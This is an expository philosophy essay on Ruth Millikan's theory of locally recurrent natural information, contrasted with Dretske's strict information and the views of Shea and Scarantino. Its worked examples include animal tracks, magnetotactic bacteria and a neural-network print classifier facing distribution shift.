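# Millikan's local natural information and the training distribution of a neural network

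## What is natural information, and why is a perfect correlation too much to ask?

Natural information is what one state of affairs indicates about another without anyone intending it. Smoke over a ridge indicates a fire, and a line of prints in the snow indicates that a bird has walked there. Philosophers became interested in such cases because they hoped to use them to explain thought. If tracks can be about a bird without a mind to make them so, perhaps brain states can be about things in a similar way. Fred Dretske gave this idea its best-known form in his 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that he required too much of a sign. On her account, a sign carries information only within a limited domain, a region of space, time or circumstance in which its correlation with what it signifies persists for a reason.

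Artificial neural networks are a new kind of case for this dispute. A network learns from a finite set of examples, and what it learns depends on the correlations in them. Researchers often describe part of a trained network as representing, say, a curve or a dog's ear. Whether they are right may depend on whether the examples supply something like Millikan's limited domain, and on what happens to the supposed meaning when the network receives inputs of another kind.

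### Signs that cannot be false

Tracks indicate a bird only if a bird made them. Chediak (2014), in *Representação e contexto*, a study of Millikan's disagreement with Dretske, gives the parallel case of smoke, which carries information about fire only if fire produced it. If the smoke comes from a film crew's smoke machine, it carries no information about a fire, and a hiker who sees it and calls the fire brigade is mistaken, not misinformed by the smoke. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, likewise says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

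The hiker's belief, by contrast, has content, which is how a representation represents the world to be, and content can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Nothing in the scene carries the information that a cat is there, since there is no cat, but the content of the person's representation is still *cat*. So content cannot simply be information, and anyone who wants to explain content in terms of information needs a further ingredient that allows a representation to have a content without carrying the corresponding information.

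The usual ingredient is function. A thing's function is the effect for which selection, or some process like it, retained things of that type, and a thing can fail to perform its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, even in a person whose gland cannot secrete any. Millikan adds the consumer, the mechanism that uses a representation. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* explains the term with vervet monkeys, which run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at a second and look down at a third. The monkey that hears the call is the consumer, and its response determines what the call represents. The call at which monkeys look up is true when an eagle is near, because that is when looking up helps a monkey to survive. If a monkey gives that call when no eagle is near, the call is false and carries no information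 that an eagle is near.

### Dretske's definition

Dretske took his start from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures amounts of information. A throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely possibilities to one and so generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. That figure leaves open what the information is. Communication theory mostly deals in averages, and, as Dretske remarks, there is no meaningful average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He wanted to say what a single signal tells about its source. His definition is this. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

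P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is something at the source, F is a property it may have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities there. The needle of a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the needle's position, the probability of there being petrol is 1. The second clause requires that the matter was still open before the signal came. Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* illustrates the role of k with a message about where John is. If you already know that he must be at the gym, the office or the bar, you can conclude from a message that he is at neither the gym nor the office that he is at the bar. Without that knowledge, you learn much less from the same message.

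Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than, say, 0.9. First, suppose the threshold were 0.9, and a signal gave s a probability of 0.91 of being F and the same probability of being G. The signal would carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G. But the probability that s is both could be as low as 0.82, so the signal might not carry the information that s is F and G, which is absurd. Second, information could be lost along a chain even if every link met the threshold. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable. This would violate what Dretske calls the xerox principle, that a perfect copy of a copy should lose nothing. Third, if someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you do not know from the make-up of the bag alone that the ball is red, and Dretske sees no reason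 to say that you have the information that it is.

A run of coincidences, however long, is not enough either. A thermometer on my wall carries information about my room but none about yours, even if both rooms are at 72 degrees, because it would have given the same reading if your room had been colder. Dretske therefore requires the signal to depend lawfully on its source, in a way that would have held if things had gone differently. A second formulation, which Scarantino sets beside the first, drops the background knowledge k and requires the signal to guarantee, by a law of nature or logic, that s is F.

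### Channel conditions

One worry is that nothing meets this standard. Even in a well-made voltmeter, the spring could weaken, the resistance of the leads could change, or someone could tamper with it. If these count as live possibilities, the probability of the voltage given the reading falls below 1, and the instrument carries no information about the voltage. Dretske thinks this worry misunderstands what probabilities are for: "If every logical possibility is deemed a possibility, then everything is noise." Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty even though it contains air.

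Dretske's remedy is the notion of channel conditions, the stable and enduring circumstances that one holds fixed while asking how a signal varies with its source. The spring's elasticity is a channel condition, so its possible failure gets a probability of 0 and drops out of the calculation. But Dretske does not exclude every improbable possibility. Suppose you see Jimmy come through the door. If it could have been his twin brother Johnny, you lack the information that it is Jimmy, even though Johnny rarely comes home this early. Dretske concedes that what one treats as stable enough to be a channel condition is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, and he replies that our ordinary talk of knowledge is loose in the same way.

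### What an animal can get

Millikan's first difficulty is that such perfect correlations are rarely available to animals. She argues in *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001) that most of what an animal needs to know about its surroundings does not come to it as information in Dretske's original sense. Chediak gives an example in which one species leaves prints in a wood and a second species can leave identical ones. By Dretske's definition, the prints indicate at most that one of the two species has passed, not that the first has. Yet a predator in a wood where only the first species lives would find plenty of prey by following them.

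Dretske could say that the absence of the second species is a channel condition in that wood. This seems to me a fair reply, but it concedes a lot, because it relies on a fact about which species live in one wood where the theory was supposed to rely on a law. It also doesn't help with less tidy cases, such as Scarantino's example of a ringing doorbell. Perhaps sound wiring is a channel condition, and perhaps so is the absence of a demon who presses the button. But children who ring and run away are common enough to keep the probability of a visitor at the door below 1. Scarantino thinks most signals of practical interest are in the same position. Suppes had already made the demand for a probability of 1 his central objection in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's theory, though he did not think it fatal to the general plan.

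The strict definition also causes a problem for anyone who bases content on it. Suppose a creature lives among Xs and Ys and cannot tell them apart. None of its internal states ever raises the probability of an X to 1, so none carries the information that an X is present. It seems to follow that the creature cannot have a concept of Xs that excludes Ys. Millikan accepts that Dretske's original definition has this consequence. In *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* she proposes a softer kind of information, which allows a creature to represent Xs without being able to tell them from Ys.

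Her second difficulty concerns individuals. A child who sees a certain face learns that its mother has come in, not just that some woman with those features has. But laws of nature, as usually understood, are general rather than about particular people, so no law connects that face with that woman. The connection depends on the child's surroundings, where nobody else who looks like her comes to the house. As Chediak reports the complaint, Dretske explains how a sign can indicate that something is F, but not what makes the sign about this individual rather than another.

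Dretske's own examples support Millikan here. He writes that fingerprints carry information about who handled the gun, and that you can learn from three quick knocks, a pause and three more that your friend has arrived. The second case depends on a private arrangement between two people, not on a law of nature. Millikan observes that Dretske often seems to work with a less strict notion than the one he defined. He later relaxed the definition too. In a 1988 passage quoted by Scarantino, the correlation must still be perfect, but the condition that explains why it persists need not be lawful.

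Chediak thinks Millikan is right about the first difficulty but only partly right about the second, since an account that ignores context can still explain the more abstract representations that some animals form. She adds that the first criticism does little harm to the rest of Dretske's theory, because he can adopt a less strict notion of information. That seems correct, but anyone who adopts one still has to address the bag of red balls, and chains of signs that lose a little information at each link. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* compares several later theories that still accept imperfect correlation but disagree about what else a sign needs.

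### A small classifier

Suppose a wildlife service wants a program to sort photographs of prints in the snow into "fox" and "lynx". Over one winter, rangers in a single forest take 2,000 photographs and label each with the animal they believe made the print. These labelled photographs are the training data. The program is a neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from the layer before, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result, called its activation. Training goes through the photographs many times, adjusting the weights slightly at each step to bring the last layer's answer closer to the ranger's label.

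Suppose that after training, one unit in a middle layer is highly active whenever a print shows claw marks. Fox prints usually show them, but lynx prints usually do not, because a lynx walks with its claws drawn in. That unit is a feature, meaning a unit or a direction in the network's activations that we can treat as a single variable and that may represent something. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the activations of several units. A network may spread across many units what an investigator hoped to find in one. The feature's consumer is the later layers, together with whatever acts on the output, such as a warden who decides where to put up fences. This does not yet settle whether the feature has content, or whether that content would be *claw marks* or *fox*.

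The training distribution is a probability distribution, P(x, y), over pairs of an image x and a label y. Statisticians model the 2,000 labelled photographs as draws from it, but nobody ever observes the distribution itself. It also differs from the data-generating process, the events in the world that produced the data: foxes and lynxes crossing the snow, rangers choosing to photograph near the road, and a ranger sometimes writing down the wrong animal.

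Next winter the service uses the network in a second forest, beside a village, where dogs also leave clawed prints. This forest is a new environment, meaning a different setting from which data come. (Machine-learning researchers often call an environment a "domain", but here that word keeps Millikan's sense.) The images the network receives no longer follow the training distribution. Any such difference in inputs or labels is called a distribution shift. The unit responds to a dog's print as it did to a fox's, and the network classifies the print as "fox". A shift can also occur in the labels alone, as when the second forest's rangers label prints "lynx" that the first forest's rangers labelled "fox".

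Dretske wrote about gauges and neurons, but his definition also applies to this unit. In the second forest, the unit's activity does not carry the information that a fox has passed, because a dog might have passed instead. It probably did not carry that information in the first forest either. Even if foxes made every clawed print in the 2,000 photographs, a perfect record in a finite sample is not the same as a conditional probability of 1. A lynx, for example, extends its claws on ice and could leave a clawed print there.

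## What does Millikan mean by information that holds only locally?

Millikan replaces Dretske's conditional probability of 1 with a local correlation that persists for a reason. Her example, in the 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, involves two neighbouring places, which we can take to be woods. Quail leave tracks in one wood, and pheasants leave tracks of exactly the same shape in the next. The tracks are natural signs of quail in the first wood and of pheasants in the second. You would have to know which wood you were in to tell which bird a track is a sign of, because examining the track more closely would not help.

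### The parts of the account

A single bird print in the mud is a token, and the shape it shares with other prints is a type. Millikan calls such a type a locally recurrent natural sign. It is recurrent because birds keep making new prints of that shape, and local because those prints correlate with the same thing only within limits.

A token signifies a state of affairs, not an object. A print signifies that a quail walked here a little while ago, so the correlation is between prints at a place and quail at that place not long before. Bar-On makes the same point about the weather in *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts*, a set of notes, lightly edited by Millikan, on her 2017 book. Strictly speaking, the correlation is between black clouds at a certain time and place and rain at that place shortly afterwards, not simply between black clouds and rain.

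Even a very high correlation carries information only if it is non-accidental. According to Metapsychology's review of *Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan counts a correlation as non-accidental only if there is a reason why it persists or recurs at other times and places. If, for a fortnight, a church bell happened to ring every time a quail crossed a certain path, the bell would carry no information about quail, because nothing would keep the correlation going. In the quail wood, the correlation between tracks and quail persists because young quail grow the same feet as their parents, quail go on living in the wood, and few other birds with such feet live there.

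*Philosophy of Lang/Semantics*, another review of the 2004 book, on LINGUIST List, stresses that a sign and what it signifies need not cause one another. Polaris, one of Millikan's 2017 examples, indicates north although neither causes the other. In *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs*, she argues that a true sentence spoken in the normal way is also a locally recurrent natural sign. One person says "it's raining" because she has looked out of the window and another because he has heard the gutter, so the causal paths differ. But it is no accident that the words keep coinciding with rain, and Millikan's primary criterion is that the coincidence is not accidental.

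The last part is the domain, which extends as far as the reason holds. For the prints, it ends where the pheasants' range begins. For the child who recognises its mother's face, the reason is that people's features change slowly, so the face that went with the mother last year still goes with her now. The domain is the times and places in which this holds and no double of her appears.

Here is one way to fit the parts together, in the style of Dretske's definition, though the notation is not Millikan's. A token t of type T carries the local natural information that S is the case if and only if t lies in a domain D such that

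1. P(S | T, D) > P(S | D), so that within D a sign of type T makes S more probable;
2. this correlation persists throughout D for some reason R;
3. S is in fact the case; and
4. t goes with S on this occasion because of R.

### One shape, several correlations

Suppose that quail make 95% of the prints of this shape in the quail wood and 2% of those in the pheasant wood. The rest are the work of pheasants, some of which stray across the boundary. Then

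P(quail | print, quail wood) = 0.95 and P(quail | print, pheasant wood) = 0.02.

Someone who pools equal numbers of prints from the two woods will get (0.95 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.485. If they instead collect nine prints from the pheasant wood for every one from the quail wood, they will get (0.95 + 9 × 0.02) / 10 = 0.113. The birds' habits are the same in both surveys, and the results differ only because the woods are sampled in different proportions.

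The correlation between prints and quail is defined only relative to a domain. The pooled figure of 48.5% depends on how many prints the collector took from each side, so it isn't the real figure from which the other two depart locally. Any statistic raises this difficulty, known as the reference class problem. Millikan responds in 2004 by using the reason for a correlation to fix its boundaries. Here the boundary is the edge of the quail wood, where the facts that keep prints correlated with quail stop holding.

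An animal does not have to know any of this. A fox that happens to spend its life in the quail wood can treat every print as a quail's and eat well.

### From "soft" information to infosigns

Millikan developed this account in stages. *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* appeared as an appendix to her book *On Clear and Confused Ideas* in 2000 and as a separate paper in 2001. At that point she offers only her "softer" view of natural information, and she keeps Dretske's strict definition alongside it. She thinks that one fundamental kind of perception depends on information in Dretske's strict sense, but that more sophisticated inner representations do not.

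*Varieties of Meaning* developed this into a theory. Chapter 3 covers the locally recurrent sign and the domain, and chapter 4 explains how signs vary and how one sign can contain another. In the book, Millikan describes the natural sign as "at root an epistemic notion". Signs matter to her because animals learn about the world from them.

Three years later, in a reply to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Millikan conceded that these chapters had put the idea confusingly. Shea had proposed that simple representations must carry what he called correlational information. Most of their disagreement was about content, but Millikan also argued that simple representational systems use locally recurrent information, not Shea's correlational kind. She presented this as clarifying her 2004 view, not changing it.

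Millikan (2012), in *Natural Signs*, changes her account by treating natural information as an affordance. An affordance is something that surroundings offer to a particular kind of animal, as a branch offers a perch to a finch but not to a cow. A print then carries information *for* an animal or a species that could interpret it. Millikan claims that this solves the reference class problem, which she now thinks undermined the earlier correlational accounts. She also allows for natural signs that do not depend on a correlation at all.

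A companion piece, "Natural Information, Intentional Signs and Animal Communication", was already in press. It appeared in 2013 in *Animal Communication Theory*, edited by Ulrich Stegmann, and applies the account to the signals that animals send one another. The book's index lists both correlational signs and correlational information within Millikan's chapter. In the reply to Shea, "correlational information" stands for his notion, but by 2017 she was using the phrase for her own.

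That later work is *Beyond Concepts* (2017), whose central term is *infosign*. An infosign is a particular thing, such as one print or one cloud, not a type. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives Millikan's example of black clouds that bring snow instead of rain. Those clouds are infosigns of snow, even though they look just like the clouds that are infosigns of rain. So a shape or look has no meaning of its own that a domain then restricts. Each token belongs to a family of signs that correspond to what they signify for the same reason and by the same rule, and an interpreter has to work out which family a token belongs to.

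The book also keeps the relation to an animal, which Millikan explains by comparing signs to food. Grass is there whether or not anything eats it, but whether it can serve as food depends on an animal's digestion. Similarly, whether something can serve as a sign depends on an animal's cognitive system. According to Bar-On, the animal must live where the correlation holds, be able to recognise the sign, meet enough examples to learn the correlation, and be able to read other signs that mark where the correlation stops holding.

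The same print can be a stronger sign for one animal than for another, because Millikan measures a sign's strength within the class of cases that the animal relies on. For the fox that never leaves the quail wood, the strength is 95%. A second fox hunts in both woods, meets equal numbers of prints in each and ignores which wood it is in. For that fox, the print's strength is 48.5%. A third fox also hunts in both woods but has learned that they meet at a stream, so it can follow prints on the quail wood's side, where their strength is 95%, and ignore those on the other.

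### How a sign varies with what it signifies

Prints differ from one another, and the differences carry information too. A print two metres further on signifies a quail two metres further on. A print that points north signifies a quail that was heading north, and one with crumbling edges signifies a quail that passed some time ago. We can describe a print by its place p, its direction d and the degree c to which its edges have crumbled. A single rule then covers all the prints in the wood:

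(p, d, c) → a quail was at p, heading in direction d, g(c) hours ago,

where g gives the time that mud in this wood takes to crumble that far. Changing one element of the sign changes one element of what it signifies and leaves the others alone.

This is why a natural sign can carry new information. A footprint in mud may lie where nobody has ever seen one, and point in a direction no earlier print had, and still signify something definite. Millikan holds that natural signs have this productivity, which philosophers often treat as special to language because speakers can understand sentences they have never heard before. An animal that can read one member of a family of signs can usually read the others.

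By 2017 Millikan had sorted the variable elements of signs into kinds, which Bar-On sets out. Some elements stand for themselves. When a goose performs a mating dance, the goose is part of the sign, which signifies that this same goose is ready to mate. The place and direction of a print seem to work this way, since the print is where the bird was. Other elements stand for something a fixed distance away from them, as the time of a black cloud stands for a slightly later time. A third kind belongs to one scale and stands for positions on another, like the height of a bar on a graph of a company's profits. The crumbling of the print's edges, which stands for hours, fits here. The last kind is names, such as the symbols for towns on a map, which a reader has to learn one by one because no general rule leads from the symbol to the town.

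Like the correlation, the rule g may hold only locally. After a week of frost the mud will crumble more slowly. A fox that keeps using the old g will still be right that a quail was there, but it will arrive long after the quail has left.

### Signs of signs

A fox sees a print by means of a pattern of light on its retina. That pattern is a natural sign of the print, and the print is a natural sign of a quail. Millikan holds that such chains are transitive within a limited domain, so the retinal pattern is also a natural sign of the quail. Metapsychology mentions another case from chapter 4, in which a photograph of the tracks is a sign of a sign of quail.

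Each link holds for its own reason, and so has its own domain. The retinal pattern goes with the print because of how light travels and how an eye focuses it, which is the same almost anywhere in daylight. The print goes with quail only in the quail wood. So the whole chain should hold where the two domains overlap, in the quail wood by day. The photograph is a less obvious case, because people can carry it about. If you took it in the quail wood, it would presumably still be a sign of quail when you looked at it in the pheasant wood, because what matters is where the print was. You could easily forget where you took the photograph, though.

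The probability also falls as a chain gets longer. Suppose that 98% of retinal patterns of a certain kind come from real prints and the other 2% from chance dents in the mud, where no quail has been. Suppose also that the look of a print does not depend on which bird made it. Then in the quail wood the probability of a quail, given the pattern, is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. With ten links at 95% each, the product falls to about 60%. Such losses were one of Dretske's reasons for requiring a probability of 1. Whether they are a problem for Millikan depends on whether she sets a threshold and on what she thinks about the cases in which a link fails.

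### A print that no quail made

Suppose a pheasant strays over the boundary and leaves a print in the quail wood. The print lies inside the domain and has the right shape, and quail make 95% of prints like it. On Millikan's account, it still carries no information that a quail passed, because natural information cannot be false.

Millikan's answer is that it carries no such information. On the 2017 account, as Bar-On reports it, a token carries the information only if the corresponding state of affairs exists. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of course notes on the 2004 book, likewise reports that natural signs cannot be false. Only intentional signs can be, which are signs, such as sentences and alarm calls, whose function is to communicate something. So local natural information, like Dretske's, cannot be false. Judging by the example of the clouds that bring snow,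 the stray's print may well be a sign of a pheasant.

For a print to carry the information that a quail passed, Millikan also requires that this print go with this quail for the same reason that prints and quail generally go together. Suppose a boy uses a carved stick to press a fake print into the mud where a quail happened to walk a minute earlier without leaving a mark. The print is in the domain and a quail did pass, but the print doesn't meet this requirement because the two coincide only by luck.

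Oddly, on this view two prints in the same wood can be exactly alike, yet only one carries information about a quail. The fox can't tell them apart by anything it sees or knows about the wood. Dretske would say that neither print then carries the information. Millikan deals with the difficulty using the notion of strength, which she describes as a measure of how easily an animal can tell that a sign of something really is a sign of it. In Dretske's theory, one number determines both whether the information is there and whether a receiver can rely on it. For Millikan, whether a print carries information depends on how that print came about, while its reliability depends on the statistics of prints like it.

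The separation also solves the problem of losses along a chain. If this retinal pattern came from a real print, a quail made that print, and neither happened by luck, then the pattern carries the information that a quail passed, however many links lie between them. As the chain gets longer, the animal becomes less able to tell such a pattern from a similar one with a different cause. On Millikan's definition, it also seems that when a red ball comes out of Dretske's bag of mostly red balls, the fact that it came from that bag can carry the information that it is red, since the make-up of the bag is a standing reason why most balls from it are red. Dretske would object to this result because he wanted information to be what knowledge is made of. Millikan can accept it, but only by giving up that connection between information and knowledge.

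Millikan said in 2017 that she sets no minimum strength for the correlation. A correlation of any strength can support a useful sign if ignoring the sign would be disastrous enough. Suppose that a rabbit uses one unit of energy to run away, and that staying put when a fox is near does it as much harm as losing a thousand units. The rabbit then does better on average by running whenever the probability of a fox is above 1 in 1,000. So if one rustle in fifty comes from a fox and the rest come from the wind, the rabbit benefits from running at every rustle.

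A sign must still raise the probability of what it signifies, but this requirement is easy to meet. In the pheasant wood, quail make only 2% of the prints. If a quail has recently crossed just 0.1% of the spots where one might look for a print, finding a print makes it twenty times more likely that a quail has crossed that spot. By the 2017 account, the few quail prints there are signs of quail, though weak ones. In 2004 Millikan treated the tracks in the pheasants' territory as signs of pheasants and not of quail. That is correct if no quail live there. If a few do, it seems better to say that the wood contains two families of signs that look alike, one strong and one weak.

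An animal can also make up for weak signs by combining them. Bar-On gives the example of many deer prints close together in the mud, which are a stronger sign together than any one alone. How much this helps depends on what was in doubt. Twenty prints in a row make it very unlikely that the fox is looking at chance dents, but they do little to show which bird made them, since a single pheasant could have made all twenty. A different kind of sign is more useful for identifying the bird. Suppose a fox in the pheasant wood finds a print and then hears the bird that made it give a call that quail give a hundred times as often as pheasants do. The odds that the bird is a quail rise from 2:98 to 200:98, a probability of about 67%.

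Because the bar is so low, many things will be weak signs of many others. We can't exclude accidental correlations by their strength, since the church bell's correlation was perfect for two weeks and a useful rustle is wrong 49 times in 50. We can exclude them only by requiring a reason for the correlation, so Millikan needs to say what counts as a reason.

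## What counts as a reason, and where does a domain end?

Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. Millikan has used these bacteria as an example for decades. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that follows them north also swims down to the deep, low-oxygen water where it thrives. In the southern hemisphere the lines slope downwards towards the south, and the bacteria there swim south.

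A northern bacterium's magnets nearly always point toward less oxygen if we count only bacteria in northern seas, but much less often if we count bacteria in every ocean. Scarantino reports that Millikan also imagines counting the cases inside a huge Star of David with one bacterium at its centre. This is mathematically permissible, and every bacterium lies inside infinitely many such areas. This is the reference class problem again, and a theory that relies on correlations needs a rule for which cases count.

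### The user's cases and the reason's cases

If we defined a sign's domain as every case in which its user would act on the sign, the domain would include places where the sign doesn't work. For example, a northern bacterium that a ship carries to the southern hemisphere goes on swimming north, so southern waters would count as part of the domain. We could then no longer say that the sign stopped working because the bacterium had left the domain.

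Alternatively, we might count the cases that the animal or its species has sampled, which Millikan proposed as the reference class in 2013. That class is definite, and nobody has to invent it. However, it contains only past cases, and an animal uses a sign to deal with the next case.

In 2004 Millikan started instead from the reason for the correlation. In a passage that Stegmann quotes, she observes that an animal's inferences usually rest on a correlation within some sample. They go on being correct by more than luck only if there is a reason why the correlation extends from the old sample to the new one. We can set out the idea in steps:

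1. In the cases the animal has met, As went with Bs at a certain rate.
2. Some fact R was responsible for this.
3. R also holds where the animal now meets an A.
4. So B is about as likely here as it was there.

The animal needs only the habit it acquired from the cases in step 1. Steps 2 and 3 have to be true, but the animal doesn't have to know them. A domain is the region in which R holds, so its boundary separates the cases where the animal's past is a guide from those where it isn't. A boundary based on what the animal would do, or on what it has met so far, does not separate these two groups of cases.

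Stegmann finds two kinds of reason in Millikan. As and Bs may be causally related, directly or indirectly, or two causally independent courses of events may run in parallel. The bacteria rely on the second kind, because the magnetic field does not make deep water poor in oxygen, and the oxygen does not affect the field. The correlation is more than a coincidence because both conditions are stable. The same test applies to a church bell that rings whenever a quail crosses a path. If the ringer rings at noon every day, and the quail crosses at noon every day on its way to feed, there is a reason for the correlation, and the bell carries information about the quail for as long as both habits last.

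Stegmann points out that learning and natural selection respond to a correlation whether or not there is a reason for it to persist. Experimenters have taught rats to avoid a food by making them ill with X-rays, which had nothing to do with the food. So an animal can form a habit around a sign that carries no local natural information, but having a reason behind the correlation affects whether the habit will keep working.

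### Four hard cases

*A region drawn around the successes.* In a hypothetical common of 100 plots, 20 have a white stone on them and 10 have a truffle underneath, and the two are unrelated. Two plots have both, 18 have only a stone, eight have only a truffle, and 72 have neither. A winding boundary could take in only the two plots with both and the 72 with neither. Inside it, a stone raises the probability of a truffle from 2 in 74, or 2.7%, to 1.

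Anyone who chooses the region after seeing the results can get a perfect correlation this way. Millikan's condition excludes such a correlation, because the boundary has no effect on where next year's truffles will grow, and a plot with a stone will then have the same one-in-ten chance as any other. But suppose a gardener walks the common every autumn and removes each stone that has no truffle beneath it. A stone you find in winter then indicates a truffle, and the domain lasts as long as the gardener keeps doing this. So selecting cases can be a reason, if something keeps selecting them in the same way.

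Ripples in sand indicate how water last moved over it, even on beaches thousands of miles apart. If a domain is wherever the same reason holds, these beaches make up one domain with large gaps. Quail tracks are different, because quail have similar feet through common descent. Bar-On reports that Millikan's 2017 book distinguishes historical kinds, whose members are alike because they have a common origin, from eternal kinds, such as water and quartz. Members of eternal kinds are alike for reasons that don't depend on a shared history, so new members may turn up anywhere.

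This suggests that settlers who release quail on an island extend the domain of the tracks to that island, provided that no bird with similar feet already lives there. An island where an unrelated bird has evolved the same feet belongs to a different domain. *Millikan, meaning and minimalism* (Borg 2018) quotes Millikan's phrase "historically positioned domain", which fits the quail better than the ripples.

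Suppose gulls come inland along a certain coast for two reasons. On 60 days a year they are sheltering from a rising wind, and a storm follows on 54 of those days. On another 40 days they are following fishing boats into harbour, and a storm follows on 20. Gulls inland therefore precede a storm 74% of the time. If the owners sell the fleet, the figure rises to 90%, though the wind affects the gulls as before. The 74% depended on the proportions in which the two reasons were mixed, and neither reason sustained that rate by itself.

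Millikan can say that the coast has two families of signs that look alike, but she then needs a way to count reasons. A coarse description gives only one reason here, that bad weather brings gulls inland, while a fine description gives one for every boat. One rule that suits her purpose, though it is not her own, is to count two reasons wherever one could stop while the other continued. If one did stop, an animal that relied on a mixture of the two could lose part of its success without warning.

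*A reason that fades.* The magnetic field becomes less useful to the bacteria as they approach the equator. If we treat the earth as a simple bar magnet, the angle I at which the field lines dip at magnetic latitude λ is given by

tan I = 2 tan λ.

A bacterium that follows a line for one centimetre descends sin I centimetres, which is 0.96 at latitude 60°, 0.76 at 30°, 0.33 at 10° and 0.03 at 1°. At the magnetic equator it doesn't descend at all, and south of the equator it climbs.

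In a 2004 passage that Stegmann also quotes, Millikan requires the correlation within a domain to be strong enough to have influenced the use of the sign through natural selection or learning, though her 2017 account sets no minimum strength. The correlation across the northern hemisphere is strong enough if it shaped the bacteria's habit of swimming north. So she can say that the domain extends to the equator and that the sign gets weaker on the way. A blurred edge wouldn't trouble her either. Bar-On's notes describe natural kinds as clumps that may fade into other clumps. But the average strength across the hemisphere then depends on how many bacteria we count near the equator, so the reference class problem arises again within the domain.

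This suggests that Millikan needs both answers. The reason determines how far a correlation extends, and the samples that a user and its ancestors have encountered determine how strong the correlation is for that user. Millikan claimed in 2012 that treating natural information as an affordance solves the reference class problem. This claim is most plausible if the user's history supplements the reason rather than replacing it.

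### Shea's "univocal reason"

Shea's 2007 definition already mentions both a reason and a region. A state R carries the correlational information that condition C obtains if and only if, for a common natural reason within some domain D in space and time,

chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur).

According to Scarantino, Millikan replied that this captures nothing definite, because Shea doesn't say how to pick the reference class. She has a point, because the word "some" leaves the choice of D open. Magnets that point north satisfy the definition for low oxygen to the north if D is the northern hemisphere, and for high oxygen to the north if D is the southern hemisphere.

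Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) defines exploitable correlational information. One thing's state carries this information about another's if, within a region, the first state changes the probability of the second for a univocal reason. "Univocal" means that the same reason underlies the correlation throughout the region. A region therefore doesn't qualify if it combines areas where the correlation holds for unrelated reasons, or if its boundary is drawn around cases where the correlation holds by luck. The information is exploitable because a creature that picks up the correlation in one part of the region can go on using it in the rest.

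This is close to Millikan's view, which according to Bar-On also requires a "univocal reason" for the clustering of a real kind. But Shea, unlike Millikan, doesn't require the signified state to obtain. A stray pheasant's print in the quail wood can still carry exploitable correlational information about quail, because prints there make quail more probable. For Millikan, it carries no information that a quail passed. Half of the quail wood also counts as a region for Shea, since one reason holds throughout it, whereas Millikan's domain extends as far as the reason holds. Shea's definition doesn't mention a user either. He asks later in his theory which of the many correlations explain how a creature succeeds at its tasks.

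### Does information need a reason at all?

Scarantino thinks not. On his theory, a signal r carries information about a state of affairs s, relative to background data d, whenever

P(s | r, d) ≠ P(s | d).

Scarantino regards the correlational information of Millikan's earlier work, and Shea's 2007 version, as roughly a special case of this, with an unnecessary requirement added. Suppose every coin in Nelson Goodman's pocket is silver by accident. If your background data include this fact and you learn that a coin is in Goodman's pocket, you can infer that it is silver. Scarantino accepts that such a correlation won't support predictions about coins that Goodman pockets later. In his view, Millikan has confused what information is with what makes its transmission reliable.

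The example works because the background data already cover every coin in the pocket. If you knew only that the first nine coins were silver, you would need a reason to expect the tenth to be silver too, and animals are nearly always in this position. Scarantino grants in a footnote that we may have to restore the requirement when we move from information to representation, because representation probably depends on information that is reliably available. Millikan uses the requirement in her account of representation.

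Scarantino also uses background data to solve the reference class problem. He says that a sign and a state of affairs correlate only relative to data, and that the cases an animal has sampled are one kind of data among many. He gives a similar answer to another of Millikan's objections, that correlations need repetition while some signs occur only once, such as a particular bomb's fizzing or Suzy's mitten on the path to the side door. Scarantino replies that it is rational to be more confident that Suzy is home once you have seen the mitten, however rarely this happens. This is a good reply for people who weigh evidence, but a bacterium has no evidence to weigh. Its data can only be what happened to its ancestors, and some reason must still connect that history with the water it is in now.

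Scarantino's strongest objection concerns Millikan's view that a sign carries information only about what is actually so. Suppose that measles, flu and dengue each have a probability of 0.1 before we take a patient's temperature. Fever raises the probability of measles to 0.99 and that of flu to 0.1001, and lowers that of dengue to 0.0001. If the patient has dengue, Millikan's view seems to imply that the fever was a sign of dengue, although it made dengue less likely. Scarantino acknowledges that Millikan can avoid this by requiring a sign to raise the probability of what it signifies. But if the patient has flu, she must still say that the fever is a sign of flu and not of measles, when a doctor would learn the opposite from it.

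Scarantino supports his point with the example of a rat that has learned to expect a shock when a bell rings. Once in a thousand trials, sugar pellets follow instead. On such a trial, he says, Millikan has to call the bell a sign of sugar, even though the rat freezes.

Millikan can avoid this problem by using Stegmann's account of how information explains behaviour. In the past, bells of this type raised the probability of a shock, which explains why the rat came to freeze at them. That disposition, together with today's bell, explains why it freezes today. This explanation doesn't require today's bell to carry the information that a shock is coming. Millikan can therefore explain the rat's behaviour by the strength and history of the type of sign, and attribute information only to tokens that actually occur with what they signify. The drawback is that what information the bell carries and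 what the rat should expect become separate questions, and Scarantino thinks that a theory of information should answer both at once.

Stegmann objects that if a print carries information about quail because it belongs to a type that correlates imperfectly with quail, then every print of that type should carry that information, including a stray pheasant's. Millikan excludes the pheasant's print, so he concludes that correlation is not enough. She can agree, because she also requires the print to be made in the way that sustains the correlation.

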